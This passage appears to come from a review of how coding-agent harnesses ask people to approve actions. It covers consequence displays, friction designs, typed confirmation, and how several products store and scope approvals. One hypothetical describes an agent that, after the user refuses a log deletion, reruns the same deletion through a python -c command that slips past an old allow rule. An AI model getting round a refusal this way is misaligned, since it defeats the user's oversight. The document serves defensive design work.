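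The unsafe approval rate was 30.8 percentage points lower with the consequence display than with the conventional prompt. Adding information accounts for 22.5 points of that, the difference between the conventional prompt and the log. The other 8.3 points come from the consequence display organising the log's facts differently. The experiment can't show how much the user's instruction and the history each contributed, because the log added both at once.

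Participants were better at telling violations from legitimate proposals with the consequence display than with the conventional prompt. The gap between their approval rates for the two kinds of proposal widened from 36.7 to 61.7 percentage points, so a general tendency to refuse explains little of the drop in unsafe approvals. They also answered more comprehension questions correctly, 81.7 percent compared with 57.1 percent. But they refused more legitimate proposals, 17 of 120 compared with 10 of 120.

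The benefit of organising information is much less certain than the benefit of providing it. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, after adjusting for task type, workflow length and trial order. Their 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the display may have helped a great deal or made no difference.

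The display's effect on legitimate approvals is just as unclear. The adjusted estimate is a fall of 1.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5. The evidence that the display saved time is better. Participants decided about 5 seconds faster with it than with the log, and the interval narrowly excludes zero.

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, also found that organising the information saves time. Eight people answered questions about finished agent runs, using two displays that offered the same categories of information. With the better-organised display, they averaged 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93 percent correctly instead of 80, although one very low score on the older display widened the gap in accuracy. The participants were looking up facts, not deciding whether an action should go ahead, and someone can find the right event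 quickly without realising that it makes the next action harmful.

People may also ignore the history a prompt displays. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports about 409,000 decisions from a timed browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. One command, `npm run analyze`, runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside address, but players still approved the command 64.7 percent of the time.

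The game had three commands of this kind, and players approved them 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent for other attempts to leak data or run hostile code. The absolute rates mean little because the game was informal, with time pressure and nothing at stake. The comparison is more useful because players faced both kinds of command under the same conditions. It suggests that a harness should state the relevant event in the prompt, for example that the script uploads data, instead of expecting people to find it in the log.

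### Long chains, few participants and too many violations

When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful proposals with the consequence display, the same number as with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed when the harm passes through several files. If invoice rows go into a spreadsheet, then a chart, then a slide deck, a diagram of those steps might be easier to follow than a sentence about the slides.

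Another possible explanation is that the consequence display had less room to improve on the log. Participants who used the log approved 23 percent of these proposals but 36 percent of all cumulative violations, so the scenarios with long chains don't seem to have been especially hard for them. In workflows with 12 steps, where a log is longest, unsafe approvals fell from 20 of 60 to 13 of 60. These groups overlap and are too small to show which kinds of history need a different display.

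The whole experiment was also small, and the participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, not people who review agents at work. Hossain and colleagues describe the findings as exploratory. They didn't register their analysis in advance, which would have committed them to particular comparisons before they saw the results.

The artificially high rate of violations is a bigger obstacle to applying the results. Half of the proposals were harmful, whereas Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command and did far worse.

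Psychologists have studied how rarity affects visual search, such as looking for weapons in images of luggage. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that laboratory studies typically include a target in half of the trials, and that miss rates can rise from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent when researchers make targets rare. People mainly become more willing to answer that no target is present, while their ability to distinguish targets from other objects doesn't get much worse. The equivalent for approval prompts would be a rise in both the unsafe and the legitimate approval rates.

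Reading a prompt differs from searching an image, and the effect also depends on feedback. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, it appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. An agent's user gets distorted feedback, because she finds out that an approval was harmful only if she notices the damage. Nearly all of her approvals therefore seem correct. The order of the four interfaces might stay the same when violations are rare, but the 24.2 percent rate for the best one is probably too optimistic.

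### What detailed prompts cost in time

According to Anthropic, permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions every day. At 100 prompts a day, the median times from the experiment add up to about 27 minutes with the conventional prompt, 55 with the consequence display and 64 with the log.

These totals are rough. They use a median as if it were an average, which leaves out the effect of a few very slow decisions, and they exclude the time it takes to return to other work. On the other hand, a developer who knows her project would approve a familiar command much faster than a volunteer reading about an unfamiliar company. The consequence display was also more tiring, with an average workload score of 43.0 compared with 27.3 for the conventional prompt.

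Few people would tolerate 55 minutes of this a day. One participant in the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues would rather have done the task themselves than check the agent's every step. The developer is more likely to start skimming, which saves time but loses the protection the extra detail was meant to provide.

If the harness prompts the user about only 10 actions a day, the consequence display takes about five and a half minutes, a fifth of the time that 100 conventional prompts would take. The two designs take equally long at 49 detailed prompts a day, so a team that wants fuller prompts without losing more time has to eliminate at least half of its prompts.

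The comparison between a prompt's cost and the loss it prevents can also show which actions deserve the longer display. At $96 an hour, the additional 16.9 seconds cost about $0.45. The reviewer also refuses about 6 more legitimate proposals in every 100. If each wrongful refusal wastes five minutes, or $8, that adds about $0.47 to the average cost of a prompt. In return, the chance that she stops a harmful action rises from 45.0 to 75.8 percent. The longer display is then worthwhile if:

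*p* × *L* × (0.758 − 0.450) > $0.92

As before, *p* is the chance that the action is harmful and *L* is the loss if it is. The longer display pays for itself if *p* × *L* exceeds about $3. For a possible loss of $10,000, at least 1 action in about 3,400 would have to be harmful. For a log deletion that a backup could reverse at a cost of $50, the chance of harm would have to be at least about 6 percent. The calculation assumes that people would detect violations just as well when they are rare. If the display improved detection by only a tenth as much, both thresholds would be ten times as high.

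### When the record is incomplete or wrong

The researchers made sure that every consequence statement in the experiment was correct, but in real use, software has to produce the statements from its own records. Hossain and colleagues' monitor does this by tracking where each file came from. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor attaches the origins of everything that went into it, so `report.csv` stays linked to the invoice rows however many copies the agent makes.

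In tests, the monitor correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and classed the other 6 as unknown because its records were incomplete. It also raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless actions. When the harness blocked everything that the monitor flagged or couldn't classify, one agent carried out violations in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52, and another in 7 instead of 58. Each agent also completed 4 fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. A harness can therefore block the clear violations it detects without involving the reviewer, who can then focus on cases that the software can't settle.

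When some events were missing from its records, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. In the invoice case, a script might copy the rows without the copy being recorded, so the records would no longer connect the rows to `report.csv`. If the monitor detects that something is missing, it can class the action as unknown. But blocking all unknown actions interferes with harmless work, and with incomplete records the agents finished only 76.7 percent of their harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to the reviewer instead, with a clear statement of what evidence is missing.

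A confident but wrong statement in the prompt is more dangerous than a missing one. If the prompt wrongly described `report.csv` as containing only totals, the reviewer might not open the file to check, which could leave her worse off than a conventional prompt would. Hossain and colleagues didn't test this, and they call for a study that shows participants deliberately wrong or incomplete statements to find out whether they notice.

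Links to recorded events offer limited protection against such an error. If the recorder did not capture the copying, a reviewer who follows the links may find nothing that contradicts the wrong statement. The prompt should also link to the attachment so that she can see the rows herself.

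## Making dangerous actions harder to approve by reflex

Accurate information can't help a reviewer who answers before reading it. After many harmless prompts, she may press Enter as soon as a new one appears. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that Chrome users decided within 2.1 seconds on half of the warnings they saw about encrypted connections.

A harness can interrupt reflexive approval without changing the information it shows. It can make refusal the default, so that pressing Enter no longer approves the action. It can also disable the approve button for a few seconds, which gives the reviewer time to read. Typed confirmation requires her to copy text from the prompt instead of pressing one key, and highlighting draws her attention to the detail that should decide the answer. Changing the prompt's appearance works earlier, because an unfamiliar prompt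 is less likely to trigger the habit.

Most of the evidence on these measures comes from software installers, browser warnings and phone permissions. Applying it to agents is an inference.

### Delays, highlights and retyping

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) recruited online workers for what looked like a review of three games. The third game's website showed a dialog that resembled part of Windows and prompted them to install a Microsoft plugin. Of the 2,277 people who reached it, some saw the publisher listed as "Microsoft" and others as "Miicr0s0ft", a clue that the software might be harmful.

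The researchers compared 12 versions of the dialog, including these five:

| Dialog | Installed from the false publisher | Installed from it and couldn't identify it afterwards | Installed from the real publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61% | 51% | 63% |
| High-contrast highlight on the publisher's name | 39% | 32% | 65% |
| Animated highlight and five-second delay | 31% | 15% | 60% |
| Swiping the mouse across the name | 36% | 26% | 56% |
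| Retyping the name | 32% | 8% | 60% |

With the standard dialog, people trusted the false publisher almost as often as the real one. The other versions cut installations from the false publisher much more than those from the real one, although the improvement from swiping alone wasn't statistically significant. The delay, the swipe and the retyping began only when someone moved the mouse over the install option, and anyone could cancel immediately. An agent's prompt should probably work the same way, because otherwise a delay could run out unseen while the developer is busy in another window.

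Retyping the name was the most effective way to make people notice it, but it didn't always change their minds. Of the 31 people who retyped "Miicr0s0ft" and installed the software anyway, 23 later picked that name out of a list. In pilot tests, people who had spotted the misspelling often said their antivirus software would protect them. Friction can make people look at a fact, but they still have to understand why it matters.

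In a second experiment, with 573 people, a delay reduced approvals of harmless and dangerous requests by about the same amount, so it did not improve judgement. A game asked for permission either to store a cookie or to access every file on the computer. With the standard dialog, 57 percent allowed the cookie and 51 percent granted access to all files. An animated highlight with a ten-second delay lowered approval to 24 percent for the cookie and 19 percent for the files.

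Retyping was better at separating the dangerous request from the harmless one. With it, 2 of 28 people granted access to all files, compared with 7 of 30 who allowed the cookie. But those groups are small, and the improvement over the standard dialog was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded people who knew what they had granted.

### Which effects survive repetition

In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues gave 872 people five minutes to dismiss as many dialogs as they could. During the first half, a line of text showed only the number dismissed so far. It then changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early.

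With the standard dialog, 14 percent of people obeyed the instruction the first time it appeared. The high-contrast highlight, which had worked well on people who were new to it, raised this only to 15 percent. With swiping, 58 percent obeyed, compared with 59 percent for the animated highlight and delay and 73 percent for retyping. People could dismiss the standard dialog faster, so they saw it more often, but a group that saw it only 22 times, about as often as people saw the slower versions, did no better.

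In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment and added groups that saw fewer dialogs before the text changed. With the standard dialog, heavier repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Detection also fell with some of the attention-drawing designs, but not with the two that forced people to interact with the changed text. This favours retyping over waiting, because people can wait without looking at anything.

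Both experiments lasted minutes and involved no danger. The obstacles may also seem more effective than they are, because someone annoyed by retyping has more reason to try "No" when it becomes available.

### Changing the prompt's appearance

Using brain scans, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept dropping after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better than fixed ones, both in the scans and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

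Varying the design of a warning can help for weeks, though the benefit is only partial. In one study, 102 university students downloaded and ranked Android apps from an online store over 15 weekdays. They had first passed a quiz on four permissions they should never accept, such as letting an app delete their photos. They saw about five permission warnings a day and at first refused 87 percent of the risky apps. By the end, students who always saw the same design refused 55 percent, compared with 76 percent for those whose warnings kept changing.

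Given the quiz results, confusion probably didn't cause the decline. Some students may have stopped looking at the warnings, while others may have learned that nothing bad happened when they accepted a risky app. A developer whose agent rarely causes damage would learn the same lesson. The students were also more likely to refuse a risky app after a day or more without warnings, which is another reason to show fewer prompts.

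Habituation to ordinary notifications also carries over to warnings that resemble them. If a harness uses the same box for running tests and for permanently deleting files, a developer who approves 50 test runs has also practised approving deletions. Giving irreversible actions their own layout would avoid some of this. It may also be safer than randomly changing the design of every prompt, because users who expect the design to change will find it harder to recognise a fake prompt. But users will get used to the separate layout too if they see it often.

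### A safe default

Felt and colleagues redesigned Chrome's warning about problems with a site's encrypted connection. The new version had a bright blue button for leaving the site, and users had to click "Advanced" to find the link for continuing. In a month-long test on pre-release versions of Chrome, users heeded 58.3 percent of the new warnings and 30.9 percent of the old ones. Putting the new text into the old design raised the figure only to 32.1 percent, so nearly all the improvement came from how the warning presented the two choices.

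The effect held up outside the test after Google released the design in August 2014. The share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37 to 62 percent and was still 61 percent several months later. However, most users saw at most one such warning a month, so they had little opportunity to habituate, whereas a developer might answer more agent prompts in a morning than a Chrome user sees warnings in a year.

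Users also didn't need to understand the warning to heed it. When asked whether ignoring it might lead to malware or let a hacker read their email, only 49.2 percent of people who saw the new text answered correctly, about the same as guessing. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings involved real attacks. Many of the extra refusals may have involved harmless sites, so the experiment doesn't show that the design improved anyone's judgement.

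The Claude Code prompt in Anthropic's documentation lists "yes" first and "no" last. Reversing the order in every prompt would probably achieve little, because users would soon learn the new keys. If "no" were preselected only for irreversible actions, a developer who pressed Enter by reflex would refuse the action. She could usually correct that mistake by telling the agent to try again.

### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

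Another approach makes people think about the answer before they see the AI's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The experiment found no significant difference between these last three designs, which are called cognitive forcing functions.

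When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those using the forcing designs. On a stricter measure that also counted the choice of replacement, the rate fell from 30 to 26 percent, but the difference was not significant.

Forcing people to think undid only part of the harm from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs identified the right ingredient 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for people who saw the suggestion immediately and 49 percent for people with no AI.

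Across all questions, the two groups with AI help scored about the same, at 56 and 57 percent. If the forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong but made no difference overall, they must have lowered accuracy slightly when it was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72 to 67 percent in those cases, though rounding and chance could account for some of it. Forcing designs might likewise lead reviewers of an agent's actions to refuse a few more legitimate proposals.

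During the study's 30-second wait, participants could see the meal but not the AI's answer, so they had time to form their own. A delayed approval button doesn't reproduce this design, because an agent's prompt shows the proposed command from the start. To get a similar effect, a harness would have to ask the developer what she wants deleted before showing her the agent's choice.

### From warnings to agent prompts

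Researchers have also tried adding friction to other AI tools. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) catalogues 73 friction designs from 24 papers, not all about AI. One makes users type over AI-generated code line by line before they can use it. Another makes them hold down the submit button for longer if their request is short. These two designs slow people down when they use code or write requests, so they don't show how people would respond when approving an agent's actions.

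Retyping part of the command might have helped a great deal if Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands because they weren't reading them. It might not have helped if they read the commands but felt they had nothing to lose, because they might then have carried on like the people who typed "Miicr0s0ft". An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by planting the same dangerous commands behind different approval steps and asking testers afterwards what they had approved.

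In the browser and installer experiments, the researchers also knew in advance which detail was suspicious, so they could highlight the publisher's name or make people retype it. A harness may not be able to identify that detail, and drawing attention to the wrong one could distract the reviewer from it.

### Typed confirmation for the log deletion

Suppose the harness treats the log deletion as irreversible and asks for typed confirmation:

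```
Permanently delete 4 files (408 MB) in ~/projects/shop

To approve, type the number of files: _
```

Many designers would ask the user to type "delete" instead of pressing Enter. This is slower, but the word is the same for every deletion, so the user could soon type it without looking. It also confirms only that something will be deleted, which the user probably knows already. They would type the same word if the agent were in the wrong folder or the command matched 4,000 files.

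| What the developer types | Mistake it could expose | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| `delete` | She didn't realise this was a deletion | The location, the scale and the files themselves |
| `shop` | The agent is in the wrong directory | Too many files, or the wrong ones |
| `4` | The command matches far more files than she expected | An important file among the four |
| `march-outage.log` | The deletion includes a record she needs | Other files that she doesn't have to type |

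Making the user type the directory name tests whether she has noticed where the deletion will happen. But if she works in `shop` all week, she will type the same word each time, and it may become as automatic as typing "delete". The number of files changes more often, so she has to look at the prompt to find it, but she can still copy a number like four without considering whether it is reasonable.

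None of the first three answers would reveal the outage log. Typing the log's name would, but only if the harness singled it out, perhaps because it lies outside the build folder. The harness must take the name from its own list of matching files, not from the agent. It should also refuse pasted text, as Bravo-Lillo and colleagues did, or she could copy the name without reading it.

The meal experiment suggests asking her instead which folder she wants to clear. If she answers `build`, the harness can compare that with the list and show her that two of the four files are elsewhere. Her answer would add information that neither the agent nor the harness had. This design is untested, and it depends on her having a clear idea of what she wants to delete.

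### What friction costs

The most obvious drawback of these obstacles is the time they take. A 30-second wait would add 50 minutes a day across 100 prompts, but only 90 seconds across three. Users get through some obstacles faster with practice. In the dialog experiments, the median time to complete a swipe fell from 37 seconds on the first attempt to under 5, but practised users still lost 3 or 4 seconds each time.

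Wrongful refusals can cost more than the delay. At $96 an hour, ten seconds of typing costs about $0.27. Retyping reduced installations from the real publisher by about 4 percentage points and approvals of the harmless cookie by 34. At $8 per wrongful refusal, as before, that adds $0.31 or $2.72 to the average prompt. To break even on an action with an expected loss of $10, retyping would have to raise the chance of stopping a harmful one by about 6 percentage points in the first case and 30 in the second. A developer who needs the work done would probably refuse less often than someone who can skip a game.

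People can also get used to the obstacle. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) tested ways to interrupt scrolling on short-video platforms in a seven-day field study with 104 people. A pop-up worked at first but quickly lost its effect. Fixed delays may have a similar weakness. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier research in which consistent waiting times let people prepare their next action. That is useful in most software, but it could mean that a developer is ready to press the approve button as soon as it becomes active. The paper also describes an experiment with coloured highlights in which too little friction left readers skimming and too much burdened them needlessly.

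Users may dislike the designs that help them. In *To Trust or to Think*, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. If a company chooses its confirmation prompt by user satisfaction, its users may therefore catch fewer mistakes.

Irritated users can also avoid the obstacle altogether. Felt and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study in which some participants asked to switch browsers because Firefox's warning took too many steps to get past. An agent's user often has an easier way out, since the prompt itself may offer "don't ask again". Most participants in the study by Li, Chen and colleagues had already used such an option on ordinary prompts. The harness should not offer this option for actions that need typed confirmation, because one click would let the user skip all future typing.

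## Approving once, for a session or permanently

Choosing "don't ask again" applies one answer to later actions as well. A prompt may let the user approve only the proposed tool call, matching calls until the session ends, or matching calls from then on. How long an approval lasts is separate from how many different actions it covers, but users often set both with one keypress.

### What each kind of approval stores

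Suppose an agent proposes `npm test`, the command that runs a project's tests. If the developer answers "yes", the harness runs the command once and stores no rule. There is then no approval to revoke, and an identical proposal a minute later brings up the same prompt. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, it offered only this kind of approval, and they found no way to approve an action in advance.

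A session approval also covers later calls. In Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, the user can allow a tool for the rest of the session, as GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* explains. The harness then stops prompting for that tool. The user can end the approval sooner by entering `/reset-allowed-tools`.

A persistent approval goes into a settings file. If the developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about `npm test`, it saves the rule `Bash(npm test *)` to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project's Git repository. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule also matches `npm test` followed by the name of a single test. If no deny or ask rule applies, the harness runs a matching command without a prompt. According to Anthropic, the rule covers all later sessions in that repository, including those that start in a subdirectory. The developer can delete it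 in the `/permissions` menu, and the deletion takes effect from the agent's next tool call, even in the middle of a task.

When the developer approves a line that chains several commands, Claude Code saves up to five rules, one for each command that needed approval. For `git status && npm test`, it saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` only reads data and needs no approval.

### How a harness recognises a later call

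Harnesses mostly decide whether a stored approval applies by comparing text, which can be too strict or too loose. According to GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals*, the first version of this feature in Duo, GitLab's coding agent, relied on a hash of the approved call. A hash is a short code that changes if any character does, so Duo prompted the user again if a call differed at all from the approved one. GitLab then let users approve groups of calls, such as everything that uses `npm`.

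Codex compares commands with its rules from the first word onwards. In OpenAI's example, a rule for `gh pr view` doesn't match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` because an option separates `pr` from `view`. The user would get a prompt for something she thought she had already allowed.

Claude Code ignores some prefixes when it matches a command to a permission rule. A rule for `npm test` also matches `timeout 30 npm test`, since `timeout` only limits how long the command can run. Claude Code also ignores a few environment variables that Anthropic considers safe. If any other variable precedes the command, an allow rule no longer matches, but a deny rule still does. A matching mistake is therefore more likely to cause an unnecessary prompt than an unwanted action.

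A new approval may also conflict with an old prohibition. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Execution Policy Rules in Codex CLI* that Codex applies the strictest matching rule, so adding an allow rule can't accidentally weaken a prohibition. Claude Code and Copilot CLI also give deny rules precedence. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a rule that requires confirmation in the VS Code editor overrides both permanent and session approvals.

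Google's *Policy engine* explains that each rule in Gemini CLI, the company's coding agent, has a priority number. When rules conflict, the one with the highest number applies, so a user's allow rule with priority 200 would override her own deny rule with priority 100. This makes exceptions easy to write, but someone who adds a rule to stop one annoying prompt could cancel a protection she has forgotten about.

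### How much one approval covers

Suppose the developer approves the log deletion from the running example, `find . -name "*.log" -mtime +7 -delete`. Imagine a harness that offers to remember either this exact command or every command that begins with `find`. Her choice would determine what happens to later proposals:

| Later proposal | With the exact-command grant | With the grant for every `find` command |
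|---|---|---|
| The same command next week | Runs | Runs |
| The same command with a 30-day limit instead of 7 | Prompts | Runs |
| `find . -name "*.txt" -delete` | Prompts | Runs |
| `find ~/Documents -type f -delete` | Prompts | Runs |

The last command deletes every file in the developer's Documents folder and its subfolders, unless a sandbox prevents it. She approved the removal of some old logs, but the broad grant also covers deleting any other file that she can delete herself. According to Google, prefix rules match any command that starts with the given text, so a Gemini CLI rule for `find` should have this effect.

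The exact-command grant is also broader than it looks, because it fixes the text of the command but not which files it deletes. Next week the same command will delete whichever logs have passed the age limit by then, which may include the record of a new outage. The dot stands for the current directory, so if the harness applies the grant to all her projects, it permits the same deletion in each one. The harness still prompts for the version with a 30-day limit, even though that version would delete fewer files.

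Claude Code still prompts for `-delete` when the user has allowed all `find` commands. It accepts an exact rule for a deletion such as `find build -type f -delete`, but not for the log deletion, because it would treat the asterisk in `"*.log"` as a wildcard. The developer must approve that command every time or write a hook that approves it. Prompting for `-delete` is sensible, but Claude Code does it only because Anthropic anticipated what `find` can do. A rule allowing a less familiar program with a similar option might have no such exception.

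Some products let the user choose separately what to approve and for how long. Microsoft describes a menu in VS Code where the user can approve an exact command, a prefix or all commands, and can make the approval last for the session, in the current workspace or always. A short approval can be riskier than a permanent one if it covers more commands. An agent that can run any command for one session could delete a home folder, while a permanent rule for `npm test` may cause no trouble for years. When Copilot CLI asks for approval to use a tool, one of the standard options is to approve the entire tool for the session. GitHub lists `node` among the tools that can trigger this prompt. Since `node` runs JavaScript, choosing that option would allow any JavaScript program until the session ends.

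An approval can allow more than its prompt shows. When an agent in VS Code wants to edit one file, the prompt may offer to approve the file's folder. According to Microsoft, this covers the nearest Git repository that contains the file, so a user who approves the folder for a file in `tests/samples` could allow edits throughout the project. An approved command can also have effects that aren't visible in its text. For example, `git` can run scripts stored in the directory where it starts.

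### Why a rule for Python allows any code

Python is an interpreter, a program that carries out whatever code it receives. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` would allow this one:

`python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('notes')"`

The `-c` option makes Python run the text that follows as code, and `shutil.rmtree` deletes a folder and everything in it. In the running example, that folder contains the outage log. The developer's rules for `find` and `rm` don't match the command because it uses neither program. The agent could also save the code in a file first and propose `python cleanup.py`, which shows even less of what the command does.

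Python code can also read credentials, send data over the network and start other programs. The rule therefore permits anything the user's account can do, unless a sandbox limits it. Someone who writes the rule is probably thinking of the scripts she has just watched the agent run, but the harness has no record of that.

The same applies to rules for `node`, `bash` or PowerShell. The blogger haddley, in *Claude Code (Part 4)*, chose "don't ask again" when Claude first ran PowerShell in January 2026, and Claude Code stored a rule that allowed every PowerShell command. Anthropic now states that a rule saved from a prompt covers only what the option named, and that Claude Code offers only one-time approval if the prompt can't show everything the rule would allow. This prevents a rule from allowing more than the prompt shows, but a user who sees `pwsh *` may still not realise that it allows any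 code to run.

Some broad rules are harder to spot because they don't name an interpreter. Anthropic warns that a rule for `devbox run *`, meant for commands in a development environment, also matches `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes files. The asterisk in `Bash(git * main)`, a rule that seems limited to one branch, can match git's `-c` option, which can make git run a program of the agent's choice.

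### How the products compare

The four companies' products differ in where a saved approval applies and how the user can revoke it. The table describes them as of August to November 2026 and lists Copilot's two versions separately.

| | Where a saved command approval applies | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | One Git repository | Delete the rule in `/permissions` |
| Codex | All the user's projects | Edit `~/.codex/rules/default.rules` |
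| Copilot in VS Code | All sessions on the same machine | Use "Manage Tool Approval", or "Reset Tool Confirmations" to clear everything |
| Copilot CLI | One Git repository, or one directory outside a repository | Enter `/reset-allowed-tools` in that location |
| Gemini CLI | All the user's projects, in some or all modes | Edit the rule files in `~/.gemini/policies` |

Limiting an approval to one repository makes sense because a command that is safe in one project may be destructive in another, as the `make clean` example showed. If approvals are stored at the user level, a build command approved in a disposable test project is also approved in the company's main codebase. VS Code's older Local version still supports approvals for a single workspace, but Microsoft plans to remove that version in February 2027. For terminal commands, the newer version offers approval once, for the session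 or always.

Codex reads its rule files when it starts, so a user who deletes a rule by hand presumably has to restart Codex before the deletion takes effect. Codex can also suggest a prefix rule when the agent asks for more access, and OpenAI advises users to review the suggestion carefully. Mintlify, a documentation platform, also describes a session option that covers identical operations until Codex restarts. Mintlify gives a different location for the rule files than OpenAI does, so its account may reflect another version of Codex.

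In Copilot CLI, `/reset-allowed-tools` revokes the session's approvals and clears the saved tool approvals for the current location. To revoke approvals for other locations, the user has to edit a file. Approved web domains are in a different file and apply in every location, so a user who wants to remove all approvals should check both files.

In Gemini CLI, the scope of a saved approval depends on the mode in which the user gave it. The modes run from `plan`, which only reads, through `default` and `autoEdit` to `yolo`, which approves everything. "Allow for all future sessions" covers the current mode and every more permissive one. An approval in `autoEdit` doesn't apply in `default`, where the user expects more prompts, while an approval in `plan` applies in all four modes. Google treats approval in `plan` as a deliberate decision to trust the tool everywhere, but a user might just as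 easily expect an approval from the strictest mode to be the most limited.

Google's description doesn't specify which file stores these approvals. A user's bug report from February 2026, copied on Good First Issue, mentions a file called `auto-saved.toml` in the policies folder. The user had chosen "allow for all future sessions" but got an error because Gemini CLI couldn't save the rule.

### What Claude Code users had allowed by June 2026

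Anthropic reports that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It adds that 5 percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had interpreter rules that allowed nearly as much, such as one for all Python commands.

Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all active users, 48 percent of users had a very broad rule, nearly all of the 49.5 percent who had written any. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about half of that group had a very broad rule, or 24 percent of all active users. Very broad rules appear to be common in either case.

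Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines very different decisions, since "don't ask again" could create a narrow rule for `npm test`. The 62 percent and the share of users who wrote their own rules add up to 111.5 percent, so at least 11.5 percent of users belong to both groups if the two figures refer to the same population.

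A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. People who start many sessions count more than once in this figure. Anthropic recommends bypassing prompts only in isolated environments such as containers, where the agent can't damage anything important, but it doesn't report how many of these sessions ran in one.

The share of users with their own allow rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. All these figures predate August 2026, when auto mode became the default for several plans. That change may have slowed the growth by giving people fewer prompts to avoid. Anthropic published the figures to argue for auto mode, but they come from users' stored settings, so they don't depend on self-reports.

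### Why approvals accumulate

Suppose the developer asks an agent to convert some data and allows all Python commands so it can work without interruption. Five weeks later, in the same project, she asks a different session to free up disk space. The agent proposes the log deletion and she refuses. It then proposes the same deletion as a `python -c` command, which matches the old rule and runs without a prompt. Both decisions were reasonable when she made them, but the first was for a task that had long since ended.

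In their survey, Wang and colleagues argue that "always allow" clicks and session-wide approvals only ever widen an agent's boundaries, which they call scope creep. They also argue that, as of April 2026, no production system had a principled way to narrow those boundaries again. Users can delete rules by hand in several of these products, so the claim is about automatic narrowing.

A user is also more likely to notice a rule that is too narrow than one that is too broad. If the rule is too narrow, she gets another prompt and a chance to widen it. If it is too broad, the only visible effect is the absence of prompts, so she may not discover the mistake until it has caused some damage. Even then, she might blame the agent rather than the rule.

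Research prototypes are no better than commercial products at letting users change or revoke a permission later. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only 6 clearly allow this, and 2 of those allow it only between sessions. Another 2 update their policies from the user's answers to prompts but give users no way to prevent or reverse the updates.

Among commercial products, Michael and Roesner found the clearest problem in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Once a user had given it permission to read or delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way to revoke that permission within the app. New sessions started without it, but if the user reopened an old session from the app's history, the agent still had the permission. This contradicted the warning in Cowork's prompt, which would lead a user to expect that starting a new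 task ended the permission. As far as the researchers could determine, users could permanently remove it only through the operating system, where that was possible, or by uninstalling the app.

The tests of Cowork took place in late May and early June 2026, and Anthropic may have changed the app since. Other apps can have the same problem, because a session approval is temporary only if the session ends. If a user can reopen a conversation months later with its approvals intact, the harness has in effect stored permanent approvals. Asking again when a user reopens a session would avoid this but add one extra prompt.

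### Expiry, lists and suspension

A harness could make persistent approvals expire after a fixed period. Neither Microsoft nor GitHub describes such a limit for Copilot, where a saved approval stays in force until someone removes it. Expiry removes old approvals even if the user has forgotten them, but it also brings back prompts. If she has 30 rules that each last 30 days, she will have to renew one a day on average, mostly for commands she still uses, and she would probably renew those by reflex.

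Removing only rules that have been unused for 30 days would cause fewer prompts. The rule for `npm test` would stay because the agent runs tests constantly, while the Python rule from the data conversion would expire before the developer asked for disk space. An unused rule saves her no prompts, so she loses little when it expires. This wouldn't remove a broad rule that the agent uses every day, which could still let through an attack or a mistake.

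Lists of approvals let the user choose exactly which ones to keep. Claude Code's `/permissions` menu shows every rule and the file it comes from. VS Code groups tools by source and lets the user review each one. But the user has to remember to open these lists, because no prompt suggests it, and the rule text alone doesn't show which rules matter. Cleaning up would be easier if the list showed when the agent last used each rule and for which commands. The user could then replace a rule for all Python commands with one for the two scripts it had covered.

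In auto mode, Claude Code automatically suspends rules that allow arbitrary code, which is a partial exception to the claim that boundaries only widen. However, it leaves the settings file unchanged and applies the rules again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

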